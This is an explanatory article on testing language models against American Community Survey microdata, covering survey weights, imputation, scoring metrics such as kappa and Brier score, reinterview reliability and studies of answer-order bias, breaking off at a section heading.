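# Do language models reproduce individual answers to the American Community Survey?

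## What the American Community Survey records and how models are asked its questions

The American Community Survey (ACS) is the US Census Bureau's yearly survey of facts about people and homes, such as age, schooling, work, income and health insurance. The Bureau publishes a large anonymised sample of the answers, with one row for each person. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have used those rows to test language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They put the survey's questions to a model and check whether its answers match the ones people gave. "Match" can mean several things, and the people's answers are less reliable than they appear in the file.

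### The survey and its public file

The Census Bureau draws new addresses for the survey every month. A year's sample includes about 3.54 million addresses in the United States and 36,000 in Puerto Rico, according to the Bureau's federal filing *The American Community Survey and the Puerto Rico Community Survey*. It also includes about 170,900 people in "group quarters" such as nursing homes and college dormitories. The questions cover more than 40 topics, including language spoken at home, commuting, rent and mortgages, and poverty (Census Bureau, 2026). Many have a short list of possible answers, such as male or female, insured or uninsured, and gave birth in the past 12 months or didn't.

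Researchers work from the Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS), the public file of individual records. The PUMS holds about two-thirds of the survey's responses, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021). A one-year file covers about 1% of the population, or some 3.2 million people in 2019. Each person's row has around 250 variables, and a serial number links it to the rows of the rest of the household and to a separate record for the home.

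A few columns from one row might look like this. The person is invented.

| Variable | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ST | 42 | Lives in Pennsylvania |
| PWGTP | 87 | Stands for 87 people |
| AGEP | 46 | Aged 46 |
| SEX | 2 | Female |
| SCHL | 21 | Bachelor's degree |
| OCCP | 2310 | Elementary or middle school teacher |
| WKHP | 40 | Usually works 40 hours a week |
| HICOV | 1 | Has health insurance |
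| FER | 2 | Did not give birth in the past 12 months |
| PINCP | 58000 | Total income of $58,000 |

A man's row would be blank under FER, because the Bureau asks that question only of women aged 15 to 50. A blank in the PUMS always means that the question did not apply. When someone declines to answer a question, the Bureau fills in a value before it publishes the file.

### Where a row departs from the person

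Each record has a weight, PWGTP, because the PUMS is a sample. The Census Bureau defines the weight as the number of people a record represents, so the weights in an area add up to the area's estimated population. The Bureau starts from each record's chance of selection, then adjusts the weights until the totals agree as closely as possible with its published figures for age, sex, race and Hispanic origin.

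Counting rows without weights describes the sample rather than the country, and it overrepresents people in group quarters, such as dormitories and nursing homes. According to the Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2019)*, the Bureau aimed to include 1% of housing units and 1% of group-quarters residents in the 2019 file, then added roughly as many copied group-quarters records as sampled ones. To make the copies, it picked interviewed residents at random and reused their answers, with a new location and facility type, to represent facilities outside the sample. As a result, group-quarters residents appear about twice as often as they should in an unweighted count, and around half of their rows repeat someone else's interview.

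The filled-in answers matter more for anyone grading a model. People skip questions, and the Census Bureau's *Item Allocation Rates Definitions* describes two ways of filling in the missing answers. In "assignment", the Bureau works out the missing answer from another answer on the same form. For instance, it can often infer the highest level of schooling a pupil has completed from the grade they attend. In "allocation", it uses the answer of a similar person or household.

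How often this happens depends heavily on the question. In 2024 the Census Bureau allocated some or all of the income of 31.1% of people aged 15 and over. The rate was 1.4% for age and rounded to zero for sex. Other items researchers might use to describe a person fell in between, at 12.3% for educational attainment, 18.2% for hours worked per week and 20.1% for occupation.

The income figure overstates the problem somewhat. Total income is the sum of eight components rather than a question on the form, and the Census Bureau's *Item Allocation Rate for Total Income* explains that the whole sum counts as allocated if any one component is. A person who reported a salary and left the line for interest blank counts the same as one who reported nothing. The allocation rate for wages and salaries alone was 20.7% in 2024. Still, in 2022 total income missed the Bureau's quality standard, which requires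 a response rate of at least 70% in the median county. The Bureau published the data under a waiver.

A model that predicts the teacher's income may therefore be scored against the pay of another person, who resembles her on the characteristics the Bureau used for matching but not necessarily on anything else. This limits how accurate any predictor can be, human or machine. The 31.1% figure does not measure that limit, because when the only borrowed figure is, say, $40 of interest, it will hardly ever move someone across a line at $50,000.

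The remaining departures protect privacy. Very high ages, incomes and home values could identify someone, so the Census Bureau "top-codes" them, replacing any value above a cut-off with a fixed one, usually the average of the extreme values. Cut-offs and replacement values differ by state. In the Bureau's example, a New Yorker who reported an age of 103 in 2017 appears in the file as 95. Top-coding matters when a model is asked for the amount of a person's income, but not when it is asked only whether that income exceeds $50,000.

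For the 2019 file, the Census Bureau also exchanged some households' records with those of similar households nearby. When a person's combination of traits made them easy to identify, it replaced some of their answers with values from a statistical model. It randomly shifted the ages of a subset of people, altered some weights, merged detailed categories and withheld any location more specific than a large district. The Bureau designed the exchanges to leave an area's totals unchanged, but they can still attach a wrong answer to a particular person, which is a problem for anyone checking predictions one row at a time.

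On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, limited the Bureau to two ways of protecting confidentiality: coarsening (such as rounding or reporting in ranges) and suppression (leaving data out). APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), an explainer from an association of data users, attributes an indefinite delay in the 2025 one-year data to the order. The Bureau later scheduled those estimates for October 29. Under the new rule, rows in future files should contain fewer deliberately altered values and less detail. The early experiments on language models used files from 2018 and 2019, which the Bureau prepared under the older rules.

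### Why facts make a different test from opinions

Much of the earlier work used opinion polls. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to polling questions with those of American demographic groups. Other researchers soon followed with multinational opinion surveys and questions about morality. A model that favours "strongly agree" in such a test arguably has a leaning of its own or has absorbed one from its training text.

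A model's answers to census questions can't describe the model itself, because it has no sex and no health insurance. If the prompt doesn't describe a person, the answer can reflect only the text the model learned from or the wording and layout of the question. This is partly why *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the ACS to test the method of polling models.

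Facts also constrain one another in ways that opinions often don't. A nine-year-old has no salary, and a degree, an occupation and a 40-hour week together narrow down what someone is likely to earn. A researcher can therefore check whether the people a model generates have impossible combinations of answers, and can expect a profile (the description of a person placed in the prompt) to help predict the answer left out of it. The reference data are also very large by polling standards, so the figures are fairly stable even for small groups. However, how well a model guesses incomes may be poor evidence of how well it would guess attitudes.

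### Reading an answer from a model

These experiments use two kinds of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever document it is given. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. For example, Meta's Llama 2 is a base model, and Llama 2 Chat is its instruction-tuned version. A base model continues a questionnaire as a document, while an instruction-tuned model responds to it as a request. The further training can substantially change the probabilities of the answers.

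Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues surveyed both kinds and read the answers in what had become the standard way. The prompt gives the question, lists the choices under the letters A, B and so on, and ends with the word "Answer:". A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers take the probabilities of the choice letters for the token after "Answer:" and rescale them to add up to 1. If "A" has a probability of 0.30, "B" has 0.10, and the other 0.60 is on tokens that are not choices, the model's recorded answer is 75% A and 25% B.

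This takes one pass through the model and gives a whole distribution without sampling noise. But the rescaling hides how likely the model was to answer at all. If the model put 0.03 on "A", 0.01 on "B" and nearly everything else on the opening words of a refusal, the result would again be 75% and 25%. A letter can also get more probability because of its position in the list, regardless of the answer beside it. Some companies also reveal only part of the distribution. OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens, so for any letter outside the top five, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to use the lower of the leftover probability and the smallest of the five returned probabilities.

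Repeated sampling does not require access to the model's probabilities. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts the answers. If the model answers with only a letter and the sampling settings are neutral, each letter's share of the answers approaches its probability as the number of runs grows. This convergence is slow, and after 100 runs a share near one half still has a standard error of five percentage points. Sampling is well suited to models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the letter probabilities then depend on the reasoning written in that run. It also suits long questionnaires, where each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question.

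The third way is to ask the model for the probability directly. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) calls this numeric prompting. The paper asked models how probable it was that a person's income exceeded a threshold, and used the number they wrote. A model generates this number as ordinary text, so it need not equal the probability the same model assigns to the answer letter. The paper found that the two methods gave materially different distributions. Any result therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

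### Three tasks that share a name

When a paper reports that a model does or doesn't reproduce census responses, it may be describing any of three tasks.

In the simplest method, the prompt contains one survey question and its choices, with no description of a respondent, and the output is a distribution over those choices. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the 2019 survey to 43 models in this way and compared the results with the shares in the PUMS. This comparison tests whether a model matches national shares, such as the split between men and women, but not whether it can predict the answers of an individual like the teacher in Pennsylvania.

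A researcher can also have the model invent a whole respondent. The model answers the questions one at a time, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt, until it has completed an artificial row. Repeating this thousands of times produces an artificial PUMS. The researcher can then compare combinations of answers as well as single answers with the real data, checking, for example, whether most of the invented teachers have degrees and whether the invented children are unmarried. Only the collection as a whole can be right or wrong. An artificial 46-year-old teacher who earns $31,000 is not a mistake, since such teachers may exist and she was not meant to match any particular one.

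To predict from a profile, the researcher takes a real row, hides one answer, turns some of the others into text and asks the model for the missing one. Cruz and colleagues wrote software called folktexts that does this for any of 28 census variables. Its prompt opens with a statement that the data describe a respondent to a survey of US residents in 2018. It then lists the person's characteristics in short lines and ends with a question that has two choices, such as income below or above $50,000. The opening statement gives the country and year because the same age, schooling and job go with different incomes in different places and times, so a probability that is right for one population will usually be wrong for another.

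For our teacher, the model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "above $50,000", which we can compare with the $58,000 recorded in the file. Only this one of the three tasks can be scored person by person, but a single row is little evidence of how accurate the model's probabilities are. Cruz and colleagues chose such questions because the profile does not determine the answer. Some 46-year-old teachers with the same degree and the same hours earn less than $50,000, so the profile doesn't justify a probability of 1 for all of them.

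## How agreement with individual census records is measured

A researcher who has asked a model about thousands of people like the Pennsylvania teacher has to summarize its right and wrong answers as a number. Several measures are in common use, and they often rank models differently. The following invented example shows why.

### A thousand people with one profile

Suppose 1,000 people in the public file have the same age, sex, schooling, occupation and working hours, and 300 of them earn over $50,000. The model gets the same prompt for each person, so it can't distinguish the 300 from the other 700. It can still answer the 1,000 prompts in different ways.

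If a language model answers "below $50,000" for everyone in a group of 1,000 people, and 700 of them do earn less than that, its accuracy, the share of answers that match the record, is 0.70. But 30% of the real group earn over $50,000 and the model predicts that nobody does, so its income distribution is off by 0.30.

It could instead answer "above" for a random 30% of the people. The chance that a person is above the line and gets the answer "above" is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that a person is below it and gets "below" is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so expected accuracy is 0.58. The answers now match the true distribution, apart from chance variation. Someone building an artificial PUMS should prefer this method, even though it gets about 120 more people wrong.

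The model could instead state a probability of 0.3 for each person. Such answers can be scored with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The squared gap is 0.7² = 0.49 for the 300 high earners and 0.3² = 0.09 for the other 700, which averages to 0.21. The probabilities are also perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the people given a probability of 0.3 are high earners.

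| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | Total variation distance | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Below" for everyone | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| "Above" for a random 30% | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Probability of 0.3 for everyone | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table gives expected values and ignores sampling noise. A flat answer counts as a probability of 0 or 1. For accuracy and kappa in the last row, each 0.3 counts as "below" because it is less than one half.

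All three methods have the same limited information about the individuals and differ only in how they use the 30% figure, yet accuracy ranges from 0.58 to 0.70 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.42. No method could have an expected accuracy above 0.70 here, because people with identical profiles have different incomes. An accuracy of 0.95 on this group would suggest that the incomes had leaked into the prompt.

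### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the natural measure of how often a model's single answer matches the record, but it is a poor guide when one answer is very common. If 92% of a group have health insurance, a program that prints "insured" for everyone scores 0.92, and a model that predicts who is uninsured and scores 0.90 looks worse.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the model achieved:

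kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated sets of answers if each kept its own totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Answering "below" for all 1,000 people gives observed and chance agreement of 0.70 each, while random answering gives 0.58 for both. Kappa is 0 in both cases, as it should be, because neither method can distinguish one person from another.

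Kappa depends heavily on how common the answer is. If 10 people in 1,000 have a trait, and a model finds five of them and wrongly flags five others, accuracy is 0.99 and kappa is 0.49. If 500 people had the trait and the model still missed five and wrongly flagged five, accuracy would still be 0.99 but kappa would be 0.98. So a lower kappa for one census question or group than for another does not necessarily mean that the model made more mistakes.

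### AUC, calibration and the Brier score

When the model gives each person a risk score, meaning a probability of the outcome, AUC measures how well the scores rank people. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it, with a tie counting as half. Everyone in the example has the same score, so every pair is a tie and AUC is 0.5.

The profile might also state whether each person has a degree. If 500 of the 1,000 people have a degree and half of them earn over $50,000, while only 10% of the other 500 do, there are still 300 high earners. The best possible scores are then 0.5 for the graduates and 0.1 for the rest, which raise AUC to 0.74 and lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

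Knowing whether each person has a degree does not improve the best possible accuracy. "Below" is right for 450 of the 500 people without degrees, and either answer is right for 250 of the graduates, so the best total is still 700. New information improves accuracy only when it changes which answer is more likely, and the degree never does so here. Reporting accuracy alone would therefore make the degree seem useless.

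AUC has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their level. A model that scored the graduates 0.05 and the others 0.01 would keep the same order and so have the same AUC of 0.74. But its scores would imply 30 high earners in the group, when there are 300. Its Brier score would be 0.28, which is worse than giving everyone 0.3. AUC is therefore a suitable measure when the scores are used to choose whom to look at first, but not when they are used to estimate how many people are above a threshold.

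Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from the actual rates of the outcome, which AUC does not measure. The researcher sorts people into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of people who have the outcome, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of people in it. For the model with the tiny scores, ECE is 0.27.

A model can have a low ECE even if its scores carry little information about individuals. Scoring all 1,000 people 0.3 gives an ECE of zero, even though the score is 0.2 too low for every graduate and 0.2 too high for everyone else. The errors cancel because both groups are in the same bin. Researchers who care about particular groups therefore have to check calibration within each one.

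Small samples produce a positive expected calibration error (ECE) even when the predicted probabilities are perfect. If a bin holds 25 people and the true rate is 0.3, the observed share will differ from 0.3 by about 0.07 on average by chance. ECE also changes with the number of bins and where their edges fall.

The Brier score is sensitive to both order and level. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, a review of when model-generated answers can support conclusions about people, write out the expected value of a score of this type. For a question with two answers it reduces to:

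expected Brier score = (stated probability − true rate)² + true rate × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the model's error. The second is the variety among people with the same profile, and no forecast can remove it. At a true rate of 0.3 it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the model that said 0.3 had already reached the lowest possible score. The first term is zero only when the stated probability equals the true rate, which means a model can't do better on average by exaggerating or by hedging towards one half. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. (Hou and Wang add up the squared gaps over all the answer choices, which for two choices doubles the figure to 0.42. Brier scores from different papers may differ by this factor of two.)

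Whether a Brier score is good depends on how common the outcome is. If 1% of people have some trait, a model that gives everyone a probability of zero scores 0.01. That looks much better than 0.21 but reflects no skill. A score therefore means little without a baseline for the same question and the same people.

### Total variation distance and KL divergence

A researcher who only wants to know whether the model's population resembles the real one can compare the share of people giving each answer, without matching individuals. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. When the model answers "below" for everyone, the shares differ by 0.30 for "above" and 0.30 for "below", so the distance is 0.30. This means that 300 of the model's 1,000 answers would have to change for the two sets of totals to match.

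A model can match the total without identifying a single high earner correctly. If it answered "above" for 300 people who are below the line and "below" for all 300 who are above it, its accuracy would be 0.40 and the total variation distance would be zero. Errors across groups can also cancel. A model that put 10% of graduates and 50% of everyone else above $50,000 would have the pattern backwards and still arrive at 30% overall. Hou and Wang stress a related kind of cancellation, in which a wrong mix of people and wrong answers for each kind of person offset in the average.

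Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions of answers. It multiplies each answer's share in the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the answer's share in the second, then adds up the results. When the real distribution comes first, KL divergence measures how much more surprising people's answers would be, on average, to someone who expected the model's distribution than to someone who knew the real one.

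KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If the model predicts "below" for everyone and the real shares come first, the calculation divides 0.3 by zero and the divergence is infinite. If the model's distribution comes first, the divergence is the logarithm of 1/0.7, or 0.36. A paper that reports KL divergence therefore has to state the direction.

Putting the model first also causes a problem, because the divergence is infinite wherever the reference share is zero and the model's share is not. This is common in small groups. Suppose a file has 80 workers of some kind and none of them commutes by ferry. A model that gives ferries a probability of 0.001 then has an infinite divergence from the data, although that probability may well be right for the country.

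Researchers can avoid this by replacing the zero with a tiny share, but the result depends on the share they choose. If the model puts 0.1 on an answer that nobody gave, replacing the zero with one in a million adds about 1.15 to the divergence, and replacing it with one in a billion adds about 1.84. Total variation distance is never more than 1 and doesn't need this adjustment, but it treats a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 the same as a rise from 0.500 to 0.510, even though the first is a serious error for a rare answer.

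### What a score has to beat

Interpreting these numbers takes more than one baseline. The uniform baseline gives every choice the same probability, so a model that can't beat it would be no help in predicting answers. On the income question, the uniform baseline has an expected accuracy of 0.50, a Brier score of 0.25 and a total variation distance of 0.20. That distance is better (lower) than the 0.30 from answering "below" for everyone.

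The majority-class baseline gives everyone the most common answer and reaches an accuracy of 0.70. It uses only one fact about the population, but when most people give the same answer, a model can score well above one half and still fall short of it. For models that state probabilities, the equivalent baseline gives every person the overall rate.

The researcher also fits an ordinary statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to the same variables to estimate how well the profile can predict the answers, which neither baseline measures. If the regression reaches an accuracy of 0.78 and the language model 0.77, most of the language model's errors probably occur because people with the same profile answer differently, since a method designed for this prediction is hardly more accurate. If the language model reached only 0.70, it would have failed to use a good deal of the useful information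 in the prompt.

Comparing a language model with a regression is fair only if both receive the same inputs. Hou and Wang point out that party identification or past attitudes can help a lot in forecasting a political answer, but supplying them changes the task if the planned application will have only demographics. If the input includes an interview that already contains the answer, the task becomes retrieval rather than prediction. The researcher also has to test the regression on people it was not fitted to, or it will look more accurate than it is.

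The comparison is still uneven because the regression learns from other respondents' answers to the same question, while a language model prompted with only a profile gets none of them. If the model predicts less accurately than the regression, it has failed to use information in the profile. This doesn't mean a regression would be better for a researcher who has no survey answers, because they couldn't fit one.

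### How consistently people answer the ACS

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. This further limits how well any method can predict the recorded answers, which have so far been treated as the truth.

For its *American Community Survey 2012 Content Reinterview Survey*, the Census Bureau drew 72,000 households from that year's returns and asked them essentially the same questions again by telephone. About 67% responded. The survey aimed to measure "simple response variance", which is how much answers vary when the Bureau asks the same people the same question more than once.

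A later test measured how consistently people report their schooling, which appears in nearly every profile researchers write. In late 2022 the Bureau sent trial questionnaires to 120,000 addresses, then telephoned responding households a few weeks later to repeat some questions. *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (McElrath, Fabina and colleagues, 2023) compares the two sets of answers for each level of schooling. These are some of the results for the wording then in use in the ACS, with kappa calculated from the index of inconsistency.

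| Highest level completed | People whose answer moved into or out of the level | Index of inconsistency | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 3.2% | 8.8 | 0.91 |
| Associate's degree | 4.2% | 25.1 | 0.75 |
| Regular high school diploma | 11.6% | 30.6 | 0.69 |
| Some college, less than one year | 11.5% | 75.7 | 0.24 |
| 12th grade, no diploma | 2.1% | 80.1 | 0.20 |

The Bureau calls the percentage in the second column the gross difference rate. The index of inconsistency, reported on a scale of 0 to 100, is the share of an answer's total variance that comes from people answering inconsistently. The Bureau considers an index under 20 low and one over 50 high.

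The index is kappa turned upside down. Write g for the gross difference rate, and a and b for the shares of people in the category at the first and second interview. Then:

index = g / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The index of inconsistency is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the two interviews were unrelated. The observed disagreement is 1 minus the observed agreement, and the expected disagreement is 1 minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 minus this ratio, so the index equals 1 minus kappa. Biemer credits Hess, Singer and Bushery with showing this in 1999, in *Simple Response Variance*, a review of reinterview statistics. A researcher can therefore compare a model's kappa on an ACS question with the kappa between people's first and second interviews, provided both use the same categories.

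The identity also explains why "12th grade, no diploma" has a kappa of 0.20, against 0.91 for a bachelor's degree, even though fewer people's answers moved into or out of it (2.1% against 3.2%). Dividing the gross difference rate by the index gives the share of people whose two answers would disagree if they were unrelated. That share is only about 2.6% for the 12th-grade answer, because very few people choose it, and about 36% for a bachelor's degree. People evidently remember whether they have a degree more reliably than whether they finished 12th grade without a diploma, or spent slightly under or over a year in college.

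In a profile given to a model, "bachelor's degree" is therefore reliable, while "less than one year of college" is close to noise. Merging the levels between high school and an associate's degree would presumably remove much of the inconsistency, because many of the changes are probably between neighbouring answers.

There is less evidence on income. The income volume from the same test, *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* (Posey, Unrath and colleagues, 2023), compared repeat answers about whether a person had any self-employment income. With one version of the question, 7.4% of answers changed and the index was 35.4. With a version that also had new wording and instructions, 9.1% changed and the index was 44.9. The test produced no such rate for total income, so it can't be used to set a ceiling for the $50,000 question.

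Reinterviews can overstate or understate reliability. People may repeat an answer they remember or misread a question the same way twice, and Biemer notes that such positively correlated errors make answers look more consistent than they are. But the 2022 follow-up could also understate reliability, because it was by telephone only, while many of the original answers came online or on paper. It also sometimes reached a different member of the household, and a few people's circumstances will have changed. The test left answers unedited and did not fill in missing ones. The PUMS contains filled-in values, so its agreement with the people it describes may well be lower.

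Consistent answers can also be wrong. On the old schooling question, 1.5% of adults reported less than first grade, compared with 0.6% on a reworded version and 0.3% in another Census Bureau survey. McElrath and colleagues think some adults with schooling probably ticked "no schooling completed" by mistake. A model that correctly assigns such a person a high school diploma is scored as wrong.

Opinion surveys have comparable figures. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) examined 265 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes, and estimated a reliability above 0.85 for 80 of them. Hou and Wang cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which a model matched 60.4% of held-out GSS answers from 1,052 adults when given demographics, and 72.8% when given interviews and earlier survey answers. The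 adults matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The rate at which people match their own answers, 79.5%, is a useful ceiling for the model's 72.8% but not a strict one, so dividing the two does not show that the model achieved 92% of what is possible. If a person would answer "yes" on 80% of occasions, two of their interviews agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a predictor that always says "yes" is right 80% of the time. A good enough predictor can therefore match people's answers more often than they match themselves, just as answering "below" for everyone beat random answering in the income example. A model that sees only a short profile will usually be limited more by how much similar people's answers differ.

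### Agreement can rise while the distribution gets worse

Because the measures capture different things, a prompt change might improve one score and worsen another. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested whether this happens. They used attitudes from the GSS rather than census facts, but they scored the answers both person by person and as a distribution, and compared them with a statistical model given the same inputs.

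One study gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the sex, age, education, family income, religion and party identification of each of 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey. Each model had to predict two answers: how far the person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale. Six prompts placed party identification first, in the middle or last, and presented the profile either as casual prose addressed to "you" or as a formal survey record with labelled fields.

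For answers on a scale, Huang and Lee used a weighted kappa, in which a miss by two steps counts four times as much as a miss by one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean squared error expected if the predictions were unrelated to the real answers. That expected error grows when the predictions are more spread out or their average moves away from the real average, so weighted kappa can rise even if the actual errors have not shrunk.

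The benchmark was an ordered logit, a standard regression for answers that have a natural order. On people left out of the fitting, its weighted kappa was 0.34 for vaccine safety and 0.48 for confidence in the government. Testing it on the same people it was fitted to would have inflated these scores to 0.39 and 0.51, making it an unfair baseline.

With the base prompt, the three models scored between 0.14 and 0.43. They scored clearly below the regression in four of the six model-question combinations and were statistically indistinguishable from it in the other two. Their errors were larger on average than the regression's in five of the six.

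Claude's result on vaccine safety shows how kappa can overstate accuracy. Claude scored 0.32, close to the regression's 0.34, but its answers were off by an average of 0.97 of a step, compared with 0.70 for the regression. It placed 34% of people in the two "disagree" categories, though only 4% had put themselves there. Its predictions had 1.64 times the variance of the real answers, and this extra spread raised kappa. Its average error was also much larger for Republicans (1.62 steps) than for Democrats (0.60), a difference that no overall score would show.

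GPT-5.4-mini went wrong in the other direction and predicted that every person would agree that vaccines are safe. All three models almost never chose "neither agree nor disagree", which 26% of the real respondents chose.

Huang and Lee then changed the prompts. Putting party identification first in a formal prompt raised weighted kappa on the government question in all three models, by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.07 for Gemini. The first two gains remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Kappa rose in 23 of the 24 contrasts they examined, but only seven changes remained significant after the correction. In eight of the 23, estimated squared error also rose, so the gain in kappa came from the spread and average of the predictions.

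They compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It counts a shift from "a great deal" of confidence to "hardly any" as twice as large as a shift to "only some", whereas total variation distance would count both shifts equally. On the government question, the formal prompt, with party identification placed last, brought the predicted distribution closer to the real one for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

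Averaged over the three positions of party identification, formal prompts raised Claude's weighted kappa by 0.046 but worsened its distribution, increasing the Wasserstein distance by 0.036. The increase in distance remained significant after the correction. Direct comparisons between the models with party identification last confirmed that Claude's shift differed from those of the other two.

Claude's distance under the base prompt was 0.37, so the distribution got worse by only about a tenth. The estimated squared error also rose slightly in the averaged comparison, so the gain in kappa did not come from more accurate answers. The formal prompt with party identification last is more informative. Claude's average error fell by 0.044 but its distance rose by 0.038, so the individual predictions seem to have improved while the population distribution got worse. However, both changes narrowly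 missed the corrected threshold.

A follow-up experiment tested the formal prompt's layout and wording separately. Listing the profile as labelled fields accounted for most of the gains in kappa and moved Claude's distribution on the government question 0.090 closer to the real one. The formal wording moved it 0.137 further away. Two rewritten versions of the formal prompt had the same adverse effect on Claude, so a single phrase is probably not the cause.

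The study covers two questions and 340 people and doesn't use survey weights. Huang and Lee chose their comparisons after an initial look at the results. Some results also changed when they repeated the base and formal prompts one to two months later. The formal prompt's effect on GPT-5.4-mini's kappa for the government question grew from 0.057 to 0.125. Researchers who tune a prompt on one model using one measure may need to test it again on other models, with other measures, and at later dates.

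## Asking 43 models the survey's questions without describing a person

Unlike Huang and Lee, who told each model whose answer to predict, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models the survey's questions without describing a person. Much of what the models answered depended on the order and lettering of the choices. When the researchers averaged over different orders, base models gave every choice about the same probability, whatever the question.

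The 25 questions cover sex, age, race, citizenship, schooling, health insurance, disability, marriage, military service, commuting, work and income. Most keep the wording of the 2019 form. Where the form asks for a number, the researchers offered ranges, so age became seven choices from "Under 5 years" to "65 years and over". The Census Bureau works out employment status and class of worker from several answers rather than asking for them directly, so the researchers wrote a question for each from the Bureau's code descriptions.

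The models have between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. They include OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and open models such as Pythia and GPT-NeoX. Some are base models and others are instruction-tuned. An earlier version of the paper covers 39 models and does not include Llama 3. The reference data are the 3.2 million records of the 2019 PUMS.

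### Larger models gave more even answers

The researchers first looked at how evenly each model spread its probability over the choices. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 when everything is on one choice and 1 when all choices are equal:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log k

Here p is the share of each answer and k is the number of choices. On a yes/no question, a 50/50 split scores 1, a 70/30 split 0.88 and a 95/5 split 0.29.

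The entropy of people's answers varies widely between questions. It is close to 1 for sex and low for giving birth in the past 12 months, because most women answer no. But when the choices were in the order of the census form, each base model had about the same entropy on sex, health insurance and childbirth. On all 25 questions, entropy rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in a model's parameters.

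This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models represent a more varied population. A model that had learned anything about the population should heavily favor one answer on childbirth and split about evenly on sex. Differences between models were much larger than differences between questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were hardly responding to the questions at all.

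### A-bias and the adjusted response

A-bias is a model's tendency to pick the choice labelled "A" whatever it says. To measure it, the researchers asked each question with the answers in different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical order:

A-bias = (probability of "A", averaged over the orders) − 1/k

A model that neither favors nor avoids "A" scores 0, because each answer is labeled "A" equally often. On a two-choice question, a model that always picks "A" scores 0.5 and one that never does scores −0.5. The 2023 version of the paper used the absolute value, which doesn't show whether a model favors or avoids "A".

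A model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "A" regardless of the question. If the choices are "A. Male" and "B. Female", the simulated population seems to be 70% male. If the choices are swapped, it seems to be 70% female. The model's A-bias is 0.2, and its adjusted response, the average over both orders, is 50/50.

Real models are less tidy, because the answers can have some influence as well. The published paper illustrates the procedure with the childbirth question:

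| Order of choices | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Share for "yes" | Share for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% | 12% |
| A. No, B. Yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% | 84% |
| Average (adjusted response) | | | 52% | 48% |

The shares are the rescaled letter probabilities. With the choices in census order, this model's shares would imply that 88% of people had given birth in the past year. When a question has two choices, the adjusted response is the mean of the two "yes" shares, and A-bias is half the difference between them. Here A-bias is 0.36, and the model's response depended almost entirely on the letters rather than the words of the choices.

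Six answer choices can appear in 720 orders, and the researchers tried them all. For questions with more choices, they tried at most 5,000 orders. They used at most 50 orders per question for OpenAI's models because each query cost money, so GPT-4's adjusted answers to questions with more choices are less precise.

All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which gave nearly all their probability to one letter. This accounts for the rise in entropy with size, since a weaker bias raises entropy on all questions together. A model that puts 0.95 on "A" for every yes/no question has an entropy of 0.29 on each, and one that puts 0.7 on "A" has an entropy of 0.88. The instruction-tuned models were about as biased as the base models.

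### Is it the letter or the position?

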